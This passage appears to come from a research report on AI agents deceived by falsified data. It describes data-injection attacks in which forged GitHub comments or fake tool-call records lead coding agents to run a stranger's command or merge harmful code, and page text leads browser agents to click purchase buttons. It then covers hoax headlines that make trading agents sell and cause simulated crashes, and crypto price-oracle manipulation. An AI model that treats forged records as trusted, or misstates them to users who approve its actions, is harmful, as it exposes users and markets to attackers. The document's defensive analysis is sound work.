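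Instructions to be sceptical failed even though the models acknowledged them in their reasoning. This is partly to be expected, since a model with only one tool has no other way to verify the data. Yang and colleagues found that such instructions helped modestly when their six models could make further tool calls. Telling the models to verify conflicting results reduced the adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Asking them to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false search results slightly further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on true results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

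A model's reasoning may also mention a problem that its final answer leaves out. When two Qwen models gave a false calculation as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and often contained the correct value. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning.

The general second look asked the model to review its assessment critically and consider whether any of the data could be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then raised concerns about 100% of the false data and 100% of the clean data. For GPT-5-mini both figures were 96.7%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both were 73.3%. Bayes' rule shows why such a warning is worthless:

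$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}.$$

The first ratio on the right is 1 for all three models, so a warning doesn't change the odds that an entry is false. If one entry in a thousand is false, one flagged entry in a thousand is also false. A gate based on these warnings would refuse most safe actions and still allow some unsafe ones when the model gave no warning.

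Naming the suspected sanitiser and asking whether an attacker could have planted it worked much better, at least on false data. The reported results don't include a test on clean data, so the models might have rejected a genuine sanitiser just as often. This defence also requires someone to suspect the right entry already, and that person could look for the function in the source code instead.

### A second tool that reads the source code

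The most informative experiment let agents check the database themselves with a tool for searching the source code. Those searches showed that the sanitiser did not exist. The researchers ran ten trials on each of three models. With the database alone, all three models always trusted the false claim. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never trusted it, and GPT-5-mini trusted it in two of its eight valid trials. The agents usually pointed out the contradiction and recommended further investigation.

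The samples are small, so zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and two out of eight with anything from 3% to 65%. But the fall from 100% is too large to be chance, and it happened even though nobody told the models which entry to suspect.

The source code succeeded where the work items had failed because a function in the company's own code has to appear in the source, while a project can easily lack a task record for a function that exists. The test also made the contradiction as clear as possible. Agents might explain away a less clear result, such as a function with a similar name in another file.

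An attacker who knows about the second tool could corrupt both sources by planting a matching file in the source code. The file would have to get past code review and automated tests, which would make the attack much harder, though not impossible. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test this case. The check can also fail without a planted file if the search tool reads an index built from the same corrupted database. The sanitiser will then appear in both places, and the agent will treat the match as confirmation even though both results come from the same source.

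Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested what happens when an agent's second look at a problem draws on corrupted data. Their agents answered questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue, using tools that returned false results even though the tables were correct. The second look was either a fresh attempt or a review of the agent's earlier work. In a controlled comparison of 24 tasks, each done twice, agents that received clean data for the second look answered correctly in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When all the relevant data was corrupted, both methods scored 0 out of 48.

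Fresh data also mattered more than instructions to check. In a test on 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, only the first relevant tool result was false. A single attempt succeeded 89% of the time, and an ordinary second attempt raised this to 100%. When the second attempt received the first answer with instructions to verify it, the success rate was 90%. In another set of 1,572 runs, where later results could also be false, there were 101 runs in which the agent carried out a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned corrupted data.

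A check on the raw data can work even when most of an agent's tools are wrong. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) had small language models classify network traffic from the verdicts of four detection programs. With three of the four corrupted, models that read only the verdicts were right at most 8% of the time. Another method compared the raw traffic with known examples and passed conflicting cases to the model along with the result of the comparison. This raised accuracy to 84–88%.

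This result depends heavily on the accuracy of the comparison, which was right every time when used alone. When Zhang made the comparison noisy, its errors carried over to the method. The method still did better than counting the comparison as a fifth vote when two or more detectors were corrupted, but it did worse when at most one was. Results on the solar feeder were similar, and overruling the estimate was most justified when the attacker controlled a whole channel.

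Bronder found that when Claude Opus 5 had a reliable tool for checking the colour codes, it used the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. Similarly, the Claude models on the solar feeder consulted independent meters without being told to. But few real systems will have a checking tool that is free, always available and always right.

### False data posing as trusted records

An attacker who can't edit the database may still be able to deceive the agent by posting a comment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a tool returns trusted and untrusted data together. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can comment on a public bug report, and GitHub attaches the author's name and role to each comment. A developer might therefore rely on that label and tell an agent to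 apply a fix only if it comes from the project's maintainer.

The attacker writes a comment that imitates the format of a whole record, with its own author and role. An ordinary program would parse this as one comment by a stranger, but the language model reads it as two, one of them apparently from the maintainer. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, since models often took the false record for a real one even when the tool had marked the attacker's punctuation as plain text.

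Choi and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection by what the model mistakes the text for. Write $I$ for the instructions, $D_T$ for trusted data, $D_U$ for untrusted data and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, which is always part of the untrusted data. The sign $\Vert$ means that one text is embedded in another. The attack succeeds when

$$\text{LLM}\big(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)\big) \approx \text{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U)\big),$$

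so that the model responds as if the attacker's text were trusted data. In ordinary prompt injection, it responds as if the text were part of $I$.

The researchers demonstrated three versions of the attack on real products. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ran a stranger's command, believing a maintainer had written it. The same three agents merged a harmful code change after reading a false record of a tool call that made it look as if they had already checked the change and found it harmless. Three agents that operate web browsers, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, mistook part of a product review for a button and ended up clicking something else, such as "Buy Now". The attack failed on OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, because it gave page elements random labels that an attacker couldn't predict.

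Some of the agents asked the user for permission first, but the request gave the agent's own account of what it was doing. Claude Code, for example, described the harmful command as the maintainer's suggestion, so the person approving it was relying on the same false record as the agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports of these weaknesses.

Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside these products: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases on data such as emails and comments, and in 33.3–100% on web pages. They then tested defences on a GPT-5.2 agent that did simulated office, banking and travel tasks, using 108 of the new attacks and 935 ordinary prompt injections.

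| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% |
| A filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| A model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| A plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| A separate model, without tools, that reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Rules that limit each tool's use | 22.2% |
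| Strict tracking of where data comes from and how the agent uses it | 0% |

Prompt injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, and in 0.2% without any added defence. Companies have trained models to ignore instructions in outside data, and this training evidently works, but the new attack, data injection, contains no instruction to ignore. The filter caught 326 of the 935 prompt injections and none of the 108 data injections. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request doesn't help much either, because the agent is still doing what the user asked when it applies what appears to be the maintainer's fix.

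Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. With random codes, it completed 83.3%. The codes prevented the attacker from forging a particular field, but the agent still counted false items when it had to process a whole list, such as when adding up all the payments in an account.

This kind of false record should be easier to expose than a false database entry, because the true data is still intact. Before the agent runs a command, a conventional program could look up the comment's real author on GitHub. Before a merge, it could confirm that the agent had retrieved the code change. These checks would not depend on how the model interprets the text, but they would not stop an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account.

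### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. No one seems to have published a repeat of either main study on the latest models, so the exact rates may be out of date. Related experiments suggest that the weakness has shrunk in some cases but not disappeared.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) planted a false write-up in the reference material of AI security agents. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that Claude Opus 4 had accepted, but it still accepted other false claims. Yang and colleagues ran their 90-question search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. When the four models saw the plausible false answer, they adopted it 49–59% of the time, and 33–40% of the time if they had answered correctly without searching.

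Better reasoning helps a model reject claims that conflict with what it knows, but a model can't work out by reasoning alone whether a private function exists or what a share costs right now. Trading agents therefore face the same problem when their market tools are falsified. In such cases, a bad tool may be worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading tool results could do worse than the same agents without any tool feedback.

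## Trading agents: false news and prices sent to many agents at once

An AI trading agent reads share prices, news and the record of its own account, decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and sends an order to a broker. Then it reads the prices again. The heating controller's valve affected one room, but a trading agent's orders help to set a price that every other trader reads. A simple model of this is

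$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \lambda q_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the price, $q_t$ is the excess of buy orders over sell orders, $\lambda$ is how far one share moves the price and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. One small agent barely changes $q_t$. Hundreds of small agents that react to the same headline in the same way can change it as much as one very large trader.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the US broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

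### False news and false holdings

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of agent on a replay of one month of US share prices. An adaptive agent chooses its own tools and steps, while a procedural agent always analyses, decides and trades in the same order. Each started with \$5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks. The researchers falsified one kind of input at a time.

| Agent and input | Return | Largest fall from a peak | Largest share of the account in one stock |
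|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, true prices, no news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, true news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Adaptive, invented trades in its records | 1.9% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Adaptive, a holding always reported as zero | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Procedural, true data | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Procedural, false news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |
| Procedural, invented trades in its records | −0.2% | 1.7% | 15% |
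| Procedural, a holding always reported as positive | −61.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

The false news reported invented crises and breakthroughs, while the prices stayed true. It cut the adaptive agent's return to less than half of what the agent had earned with true news, and the agent took almost equally concentrated risks. Yan and colleagues conclude that the procedural agent resisted false news better, on the grounds that its 5.8% return was close to its normal result. But its runs on true data elsewhere in the paper returned only about 1%, so the effect of the false news on this agent is unclear.

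False records of holdings did the most damage. When its account always showed no shares of a certain stock, the adaptive agent bought more at every step. It made money only because the stock happened to rise. The procedural agent's account always showed shares to sell, so it kept selling shares it no longer had. The test allowed this as short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. As the market rose, the agent owed more, and its \$5,000 shrank to \$1,929 while its reported cash increased.

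A separate log of completed trades stayed correct throughout the attack. A conventional program could easily have exposed the attack by comparing this log with the reported holdings before each order.

### Several feeds through one tool

In another test, a compromised tool server supplied the adaptive agent with prices and social media posts. On 22 October the server showed Microsoft at \$200 and Apple at \$100, about 60% below their true prices. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the server showed a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and did nothing.

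The false posts matched the false prices, so comparing the feeds would have seemed to confirm both. In the fake-news test, the true prices were still available to check the stories against. Here every source passed through the same server, and whoever controlled the server could make them agree. A price taken directly from the broker would have been an independent source.

An attacker can also write news items that falsely claim several sources agree. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) inserted such items into the news read by an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and the items changed the agent's decision about 62% of the time. The average success rate across all kinds of fabricated information was also about 62%, compared with 14% for prompt injection. In smaller tests, the false claim of agreement never changed GPT-4o's decision but changed GPT-5's 40% of the time.

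Wording mattered more than evidence. A false report that a company's chief executive had been arrested always changed the agent's decision, but removing either the named source or the urgent tone made it fail every time. Real breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so a filter that blocked reports with those features would block true ones too. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines for each fake one did not weaken the attack. The study did not include genuine reports about the same company that contradicted the false one.

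Asking several AI models for a second opinion helps less than it might seem, because their errors are correlated. If each of $N$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second doesn't. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for any number of models. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The models in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also agreed with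 one another without communicating.

### The Emulex press release

At 9:30 a.m. on 25 August 2000, the distribution service Internet Wire issued a press release in the name of Emulex, a Californian maker of network hardware. The release falsely claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that the company would report a loss instead of a profit, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was investigating its accounts.

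The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) identifies the author of the false release as Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former Internet Wire employee. He had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short and had a paper loss of more than \$97,000 because the price had risen. At 10:13, a news service ran a headline based on the false release. Over the next 16 minutes the price fell by almost \$61, to \$43, and Emulex lost \$2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. The stock closed at \$105.75. Jakob made more than \$241,000 and later received a 44-month prison sentence, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

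Several news organisations had carried the story, but all relied on the same release. A case study published by the Page Society (2023) notes that nobody had called Emulex to verify it. The company was the independent source, and it exposed the hoax as soon as its executives in California arrived at work and learned of it.

Today's AI models react much as the traders did in 2000. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and showed them four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

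| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account about explosions at the White House, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually replied that the reported explosions needed confirmation, but it sold every time it received the press release. How cautiously it responds seems to depend on how official a report looks, and an attacker can make a false report look official.

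Gemini's results also show how a model's memory can distort such tests. The researchers had replaced "Barack Obama" in the 2013 tweet with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had evidently learned about that event, which would not help it against a new hoax. When given an invented, unsourced report of an SEC investigation, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in 100%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

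### Fifteen designs without a second source

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, 14 of which read news. None of the papers describes combining provenance with corroboration from a second source. Six designs weigh conflicting signals through voting, debate or similar methods. These methods can reduce noise but do not reveal whether two articles came from the same press release.

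The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so a company that builds on one of these designs could have added its own checks. Seven designs have published code, and none of it enforces a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. That code can't send orders to a broker, so the missing limits become dangerous only if someone connects it to a real account.

The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found only one system, NextFund, that logs the path from evidence to trade. Without such a log, nobody can later establish which false report caused an order. The survey also reports an experiment in which 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade, which is some reason not to overstate the danger.

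### A simulated crash with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in one-second steps to find out what happens when many such agents trade the same stock. The stock's true value was always \$100. Value traders bought when the price was below \$100 and sold when it was above, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. Selling moved the price up to five times as much when the market was already volatile.

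Each agent held 300 shares. It made a decision every four minutes because TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, took that long to make one. The agents bought and sold with the probabilities measured in the model tests, and any agent that sold used a single order. After ten minutes, the false report of an SEC investigation reached about 93% of the agents. Without any agents, the report lowered the price by only 0.1%.

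With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with owners who held their shares.

A rough calculation shows why so few agents were enough. If others sell $s$ shares per second, the price falls until the value traders buy at the same rate, which happens $s/80$ dollars below the true value. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 per second and a fall of \$2.50, close to the 2.6% in the simulation. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares, but nearly all of them sell within about four minutes. Even if their orders arrived evenly, that would be about 470 shares per second and a fall of almost \$6. The simulated fall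 was larger, presumably because the orders arrived in bunches.

The result held in a further test that did not rely only on the table of measured probabilities. Luna made each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline and saw the prices that the agents' sales had produced. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400.

How far this carries to real markets depends on several assumptions:

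- Timing. Real agents don't share a four-minute cycle. When each had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%.
- Order size. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 still always did.
- Market depth. The simulated stock was thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react like the same model.
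- Other traders. The value traders always knew the true value and kept buying. In a real panic, some of them might believe the headline, as traders did in the Emulex case.

The figure of 400 is therefore not a forecast for any real stock. The mechanism is more credible, because the crash recurred under nearly every change once there were enough agents.

Ross and colleagues found a similar danger in a different simulated market. With accurate information, AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. But in a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline when every agent read comments with the false claim that the estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high. The comments also included instructions to use a lower value, so the test mixed false data with instructions.

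### When the price seems to confirm the headline

A careful trader might check a bad headline against the stock's price, since real bad news usually makes a stock fall. But the price can confirm the headline only if it reflects what other traders know independently, and it doesn't if they are selling because of the same headline.

Suppose a trader thinks a headline has a 20% chance of being true. In the past, the price fell sharply after 80% of true headlines of this kind and 4% of false ones, so a sharp fall raises the probability to 83%. Now suppose that hundreds of agents sell on every such headline, so the price also falls sharply after 80% of the false ones. A sharp fall is then equally likely whether the headline is true or false, and the probability should stay at 20%. A trader who still relies on the old pattern will wrongly raise it to 83%.

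Something similar appeared in the heating controller's log, where unneeded heating raised the false readings to their target. In a market, the error can also spread to traders who never saw the headline. DeepSeek often sold on falling prices alone, including in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. In the simulation, a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents trading, even though no data was false. The fall reached 35.9% when the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, so faster models would not solve the problem.

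A false headline on 7 April 2025 shows how price moves can also influence the news. Posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, and US stocks soared. The television channel CNBC showed the claim on screen while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time", as it later explained, according to NBC News. Reuters then published the story, citing CNBC, according to GBH (2025). Anyone waiting for a second news organisation to report the claim would then have seen Reuters do so, although Reuters had added no evidence.

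PolitiFact found that the market had started climbing at 10:09 a.m., two minutes before the first posts, so the headline did not cause the whole rise. An early rise for some other reason may have made the headline more believable. It remains unclear where the claim began, and this case doesn't show what part AI agents played, if any.

### Second sources, limits and halts

Wang and Saxena tested three controls in their simulated market. The first lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The second caps each agent's position and stops it from trading after a 3% loss. The third, an emergency freeze, blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The limits and the freeze use the broker's prices and run outside the language model, so false news can't make the model bypass them. The researchers also simulated the pause that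 US exchanges apply to large stocks.

| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Average fall after the false headline | Average fall after the large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Emergency freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |

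The second-source check scored perfectly largely because the false headline was assumed to have no second source. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the first, 88% of runs ended in a crash. Checking only the sender would probably not have stopped any of the four real hoaxes, because they came through a press release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts. A second-source check has to trace each report to its origin and count two articles based on the same release as one source.

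Limits outside the model work even when nobody recognises the false report, but they act only after an agent has lost money. About 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because many agents had sold before reaching the limit. The action a limit triggers also matters. Stop-loss orders, a common alternative, sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. With stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. Automatic sales of collateral in crypto lending can create the same spiral.

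The exchange pause did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It triggers when the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The emergency freeze reacts to changes within one minute, so it caught the fall much earlier. In the Emulex case, Nasdaq halted trading because the company phoned. Relying on a phone call is slower, but it doesn't depend on how the price falls.

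The freeze also causes false alarms. In a calm hour it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' ordinary trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. A higher threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. An attacker could also trigger a freeze on purpose to keep rivals from trading.

### What waiting costs an honest trader

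If the bad news is true, an agent that waits for confirmation may have to sell at a lower price. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena estimate that a news advantage stays useful for seconds to minutes. An agent that takes four minutes to decide has already lost most of that advantage, so it loses little by spending another minute on a check. For a fast agent, a one-minute delay could mean the trade is no longer worth making.

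Suppose that a stock is worth \$100 if a headline is false and \$92 if it is true, and that the price will reach \$92 before a second source can confirm true news. An agent can sell now at a price $S$, or wait and sell only if the news is confirmed. Let $p$ be the probability that the headline is true. Selling now saves $S - 92$ dollars per share if it is true and loses $100 - S$ if it is false, so waiting is better on average when

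$$p < \frac{100 - S}{8}.$$

If others have already pushed the price down to \$95, the agent should wait unless the headline is more than 62.5% likely to be true. But the first agent to read the headline can still sell at \$99.90, so selling is worthwhile for it if the headline is more than 1.25% likely to be true. Selling on weak evidence can therefore be sensible for the fastest agent, even though the combined sales harm the owners of the slower ones.

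It is therefore hard to rely on each trader to wait. An agent that checks its sources while its rivals sell misses the best price, so its owner has a reason to turn the check off. A freeze that the broker or exchange applies to everyone removes the advantage of selling first. The freeze also doesn't have to trap people in a falling stock. When Wang and Saxena simulated true news that lowered the stock's value by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the limits and the freeze, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

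## Crypto lending: price oracles that trigger automatic sales

Lending programs on blockchains act much like stop-loss orders. When a price falls too far, they sell borrowers' collateral within seconds, without human approval. They follow fixed formulas and contain no AI model. Their oracle failures are unusually well documented because a blockchain keeps a public record of every loan, price and sale.

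A borrower deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrows another. The program doesn't know who the borrower is and can't take anyone to court, so it relies on the collateral being worth more than the debt. Aave, a large lending program, measures the margin with a health factor:

$$h = \frac{\text{amount of collateral} \times \text{price} \times \text{threshold}}{\text{debt}}.$$

The threshold is the largest share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach, such as 80%. If $h$ falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Traders called liquidators run software that constantly searches for such loans.

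The collateral's price, measured in the currency of the debt, has to come from outside the program. If that price is too low, the program sells the collateral of a sound loan, and if it is too high, the program lends money that it may never get back.

### From the exchanges to the ledger

A lending program gets its prices from an oracle network because the computers that run a blockchain can't each look up a price and still agree. The network collects prices from exchanges and data companies, cleans and combines them, and writes the result to the blockchain (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026, *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*).

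*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how Chainlink, the largest of these networks, combines prices in three layers. Several data companies each calculate an average price across the exchanges they cover, giving large trades more weight. Independent node operators, who run the network's computers, each take the median of the companies' figures. The network then publishes the median of the operators' answers.

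Writing to the ledger costs money, so many feeds update only when the price has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. With limits of 0.5% and one hour, for example, the price on the ledger could be 0.4% out of date for most of an hour even if every part of the network worked as designed. Pyth, another network, avoids this by having its operators sign fresh prices outside the ledger. Whoever needs a price fetches a signed one and pays to put it on the ledger. Pyth can update a price in 300 to 400 milliseconds, but a lending program must check the price's age, or a borrower could submit a favourable old price.

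A signature from a node operator shows only what the operator reported. Attested web data shows what the website published. In one version, a tamper-resistant processor fetches the page over an encrypted connection and signs a statement of what it contained, so the operator can't invent a price without breaking into the processor. Xiong and colleagues recommend such hardware for collecting the data. Like other proofs of authenticity, though, it can't show that the published price is fair.

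### What medians and averages can withstand

Suppose seven operators report the price of a token that trades at \$100, and an attacker wants the network to publish \$150. The median, which is the fourth-highest answer, stays at \$100 if three operators report \$150 or even \$1 million, but rises to \$150 if four report \$150.

If each of the seven operators reads a different exchange, the attacker must corrupt four operators or move the price on four exchanges. But if all seven read the same exchange, they are effectively a single source. One large purchase on that exchange changes every answer, and the network publishes \$150 with all seven operators in agreement. The attack also works if only four operators share an exchange, whatever the other three read.

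Averaging over time protects against a different attack, a brief push on the market itself. Take an average over 30 minutes, with the true price at \$100 throughout. To raise the average by 10% while controlling the price for only one minute, the attacker needs a price $P$ in that minute such that

$$\frac{29 \times 100 + P}{30} = 110, \qquad P = 400.$$

The price has to rise by 300%. An attacker who can hold the higher price for five minutes needs a rise of 60%, and one who can hold it for the full half hour needs 10%.

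A single large trade can raise a price by 300%. Many tokens trade in automated pools, which hold $x$ units of one currency and $y$ of another and keep the product $xy$ constant. The price of the first currency in units of the second is $y/x$. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and \$2 million in dollar tokens, so the price of ETH is \$2,000. A trader who adds another \$2 million can take out 500 ETH. The pool then holds \$4 million and 500 ETH, so the price is \$8,000, a 300% rise.

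The trader doesn't need to own the \$2 million. Aave and similar programs offer flash loans, which require no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays before it ends. A lending program that read the pool's price during that transaction would use a price of \$8,000. A 30-minute average would hardly change, because the trader has to reverse the trade almost at once to repay the loan. To keep the price up for a minute, the trader would need their own money, and other traders would meanwhile sell ETH into the pool for up to four times its price elsewhere.

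But the average responds just as slowly to real price changes. If the token really falls from \$100 to \$80 and stays there, the average is still \$99.33 after one minute and \$90 after 15 minutes. After the first minute, a program that lends up to 85% of the collateral's value would lend \$84.43 against a token worth \$80. A borrower could take the loan, never repay it and keep the difference. The program would also start selling the collateral of existing loans too late to recover the full debt.

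Xiong and colleagues combined time-averaged prices with a circuit breaker and other defences, and report that the price error in simulated attacks fell from 55.56% to less than 5%. Any choice of averaging window is still a trade-off, because a longer window makes manipulation more expensive but also leaves the program using a wrong price for longer after every real change.

### Real trades at a manipulated price

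Mango Markets was a lending and trading program that accepted positions in its own token, MNGO, as collateral. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used what he called a "successful and legal trading strategy" to borrow cryptocurrency worth about \$110 million from it. He pushed up MNGO's price by trading with himself, which raised the value of his MNGO futures, and used those futures as collateral for the loans.

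The oracles accurately reported the price of the latest trades, but that price was a very bad estimate of what the collateral would fetch in a sale. Signed prices, attested web pages and honest node operators would all have confirmed the manipulated price, because the exchanges did publish it. The insulation over the sensor in the heated building is an equivalent case.

A useful cross-check here would have compared the size of the loan with the size of the market. If buyers normally spend \$1 million a day on a token, nobody can sell \$100 million of it at the current price. A lending program can apply this check by limiting the total it lends against each token, without having to detect manipulation.

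Rekt's anonymous article *Aave* describes a more extreme case from February 2026. Attackers took \$10 million from the lending pool YieldBlox by manipulating the price of a token whose market traded less than \$1 an hour. The oracle weighted its average price by trading volume, which gives no protection when the attackers' trades make up nearly all the volume.

The courts have not settled whether Eisenberg's conduct was a crime. In 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports.

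Part of the reason was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district (improper venue). According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), they had linked it to New York through a contractor whose Manhattan staff helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. The judge ruled that neither the contractor's work nor the attempted withdrawal was an essential part of the alleged crimes.

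The wire fraud charge also failed because the judge found that Eisenberg had made no material false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reasoning that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". This reasoning treats the oracle's price as the collateral's actual value, the same assumption on which the program lent the money.

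Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. There appears to be no published ruling on the appeal, so for now Eisenberg has no conviction over the Mango trades.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Unlike MNGO, which was an obscure token, Bitcoin is the most heavily traded cryptocurrency. Even so, Dai and colleagues, at Stanford University and Singapore Management University, found strong signs that traders had repeatedly moved its price for a few seconds. The traders were trying to win bets rather than obtain loans, but the bets depended on the same kind of oracle.

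Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract on 12 February 2026. The "up" side pays \$1 if Bitcoin's price at the end is at least as high as at the start, and otherwise the "down" side pays. Until August 2026, Polymarket compared a single Chainlink price from the start of the window with a single one from the end.

An attacker can shift Chainlink's layered medians by pushing the price on Binance, the largest exchange. The push quickly reaches the other big exchanges because traders who profit from price gaps keep them all within a few hundredths of a percent of one another. Half of all five-minute windows ended with Bitcoin less than 0.066% from where it had started, and a small push can decide a contract when the price has changed so little. Adding more exchanges to the median helps against a faulty or dishonest exchange, but much less against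 someone who moves the price all the exchanges share.

The study compared trading on Binance in the eight weeks after the launch with a period in 2025 before Polymarket had any such contracts. Three changes point to manipulation:

- In the last ten seconds of each window, the gap between buying and selling was about 50% larger than before, relative to the rest of the window.
- This jump was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows in which the bet was still nearly even, where a push was most likely to change the result.
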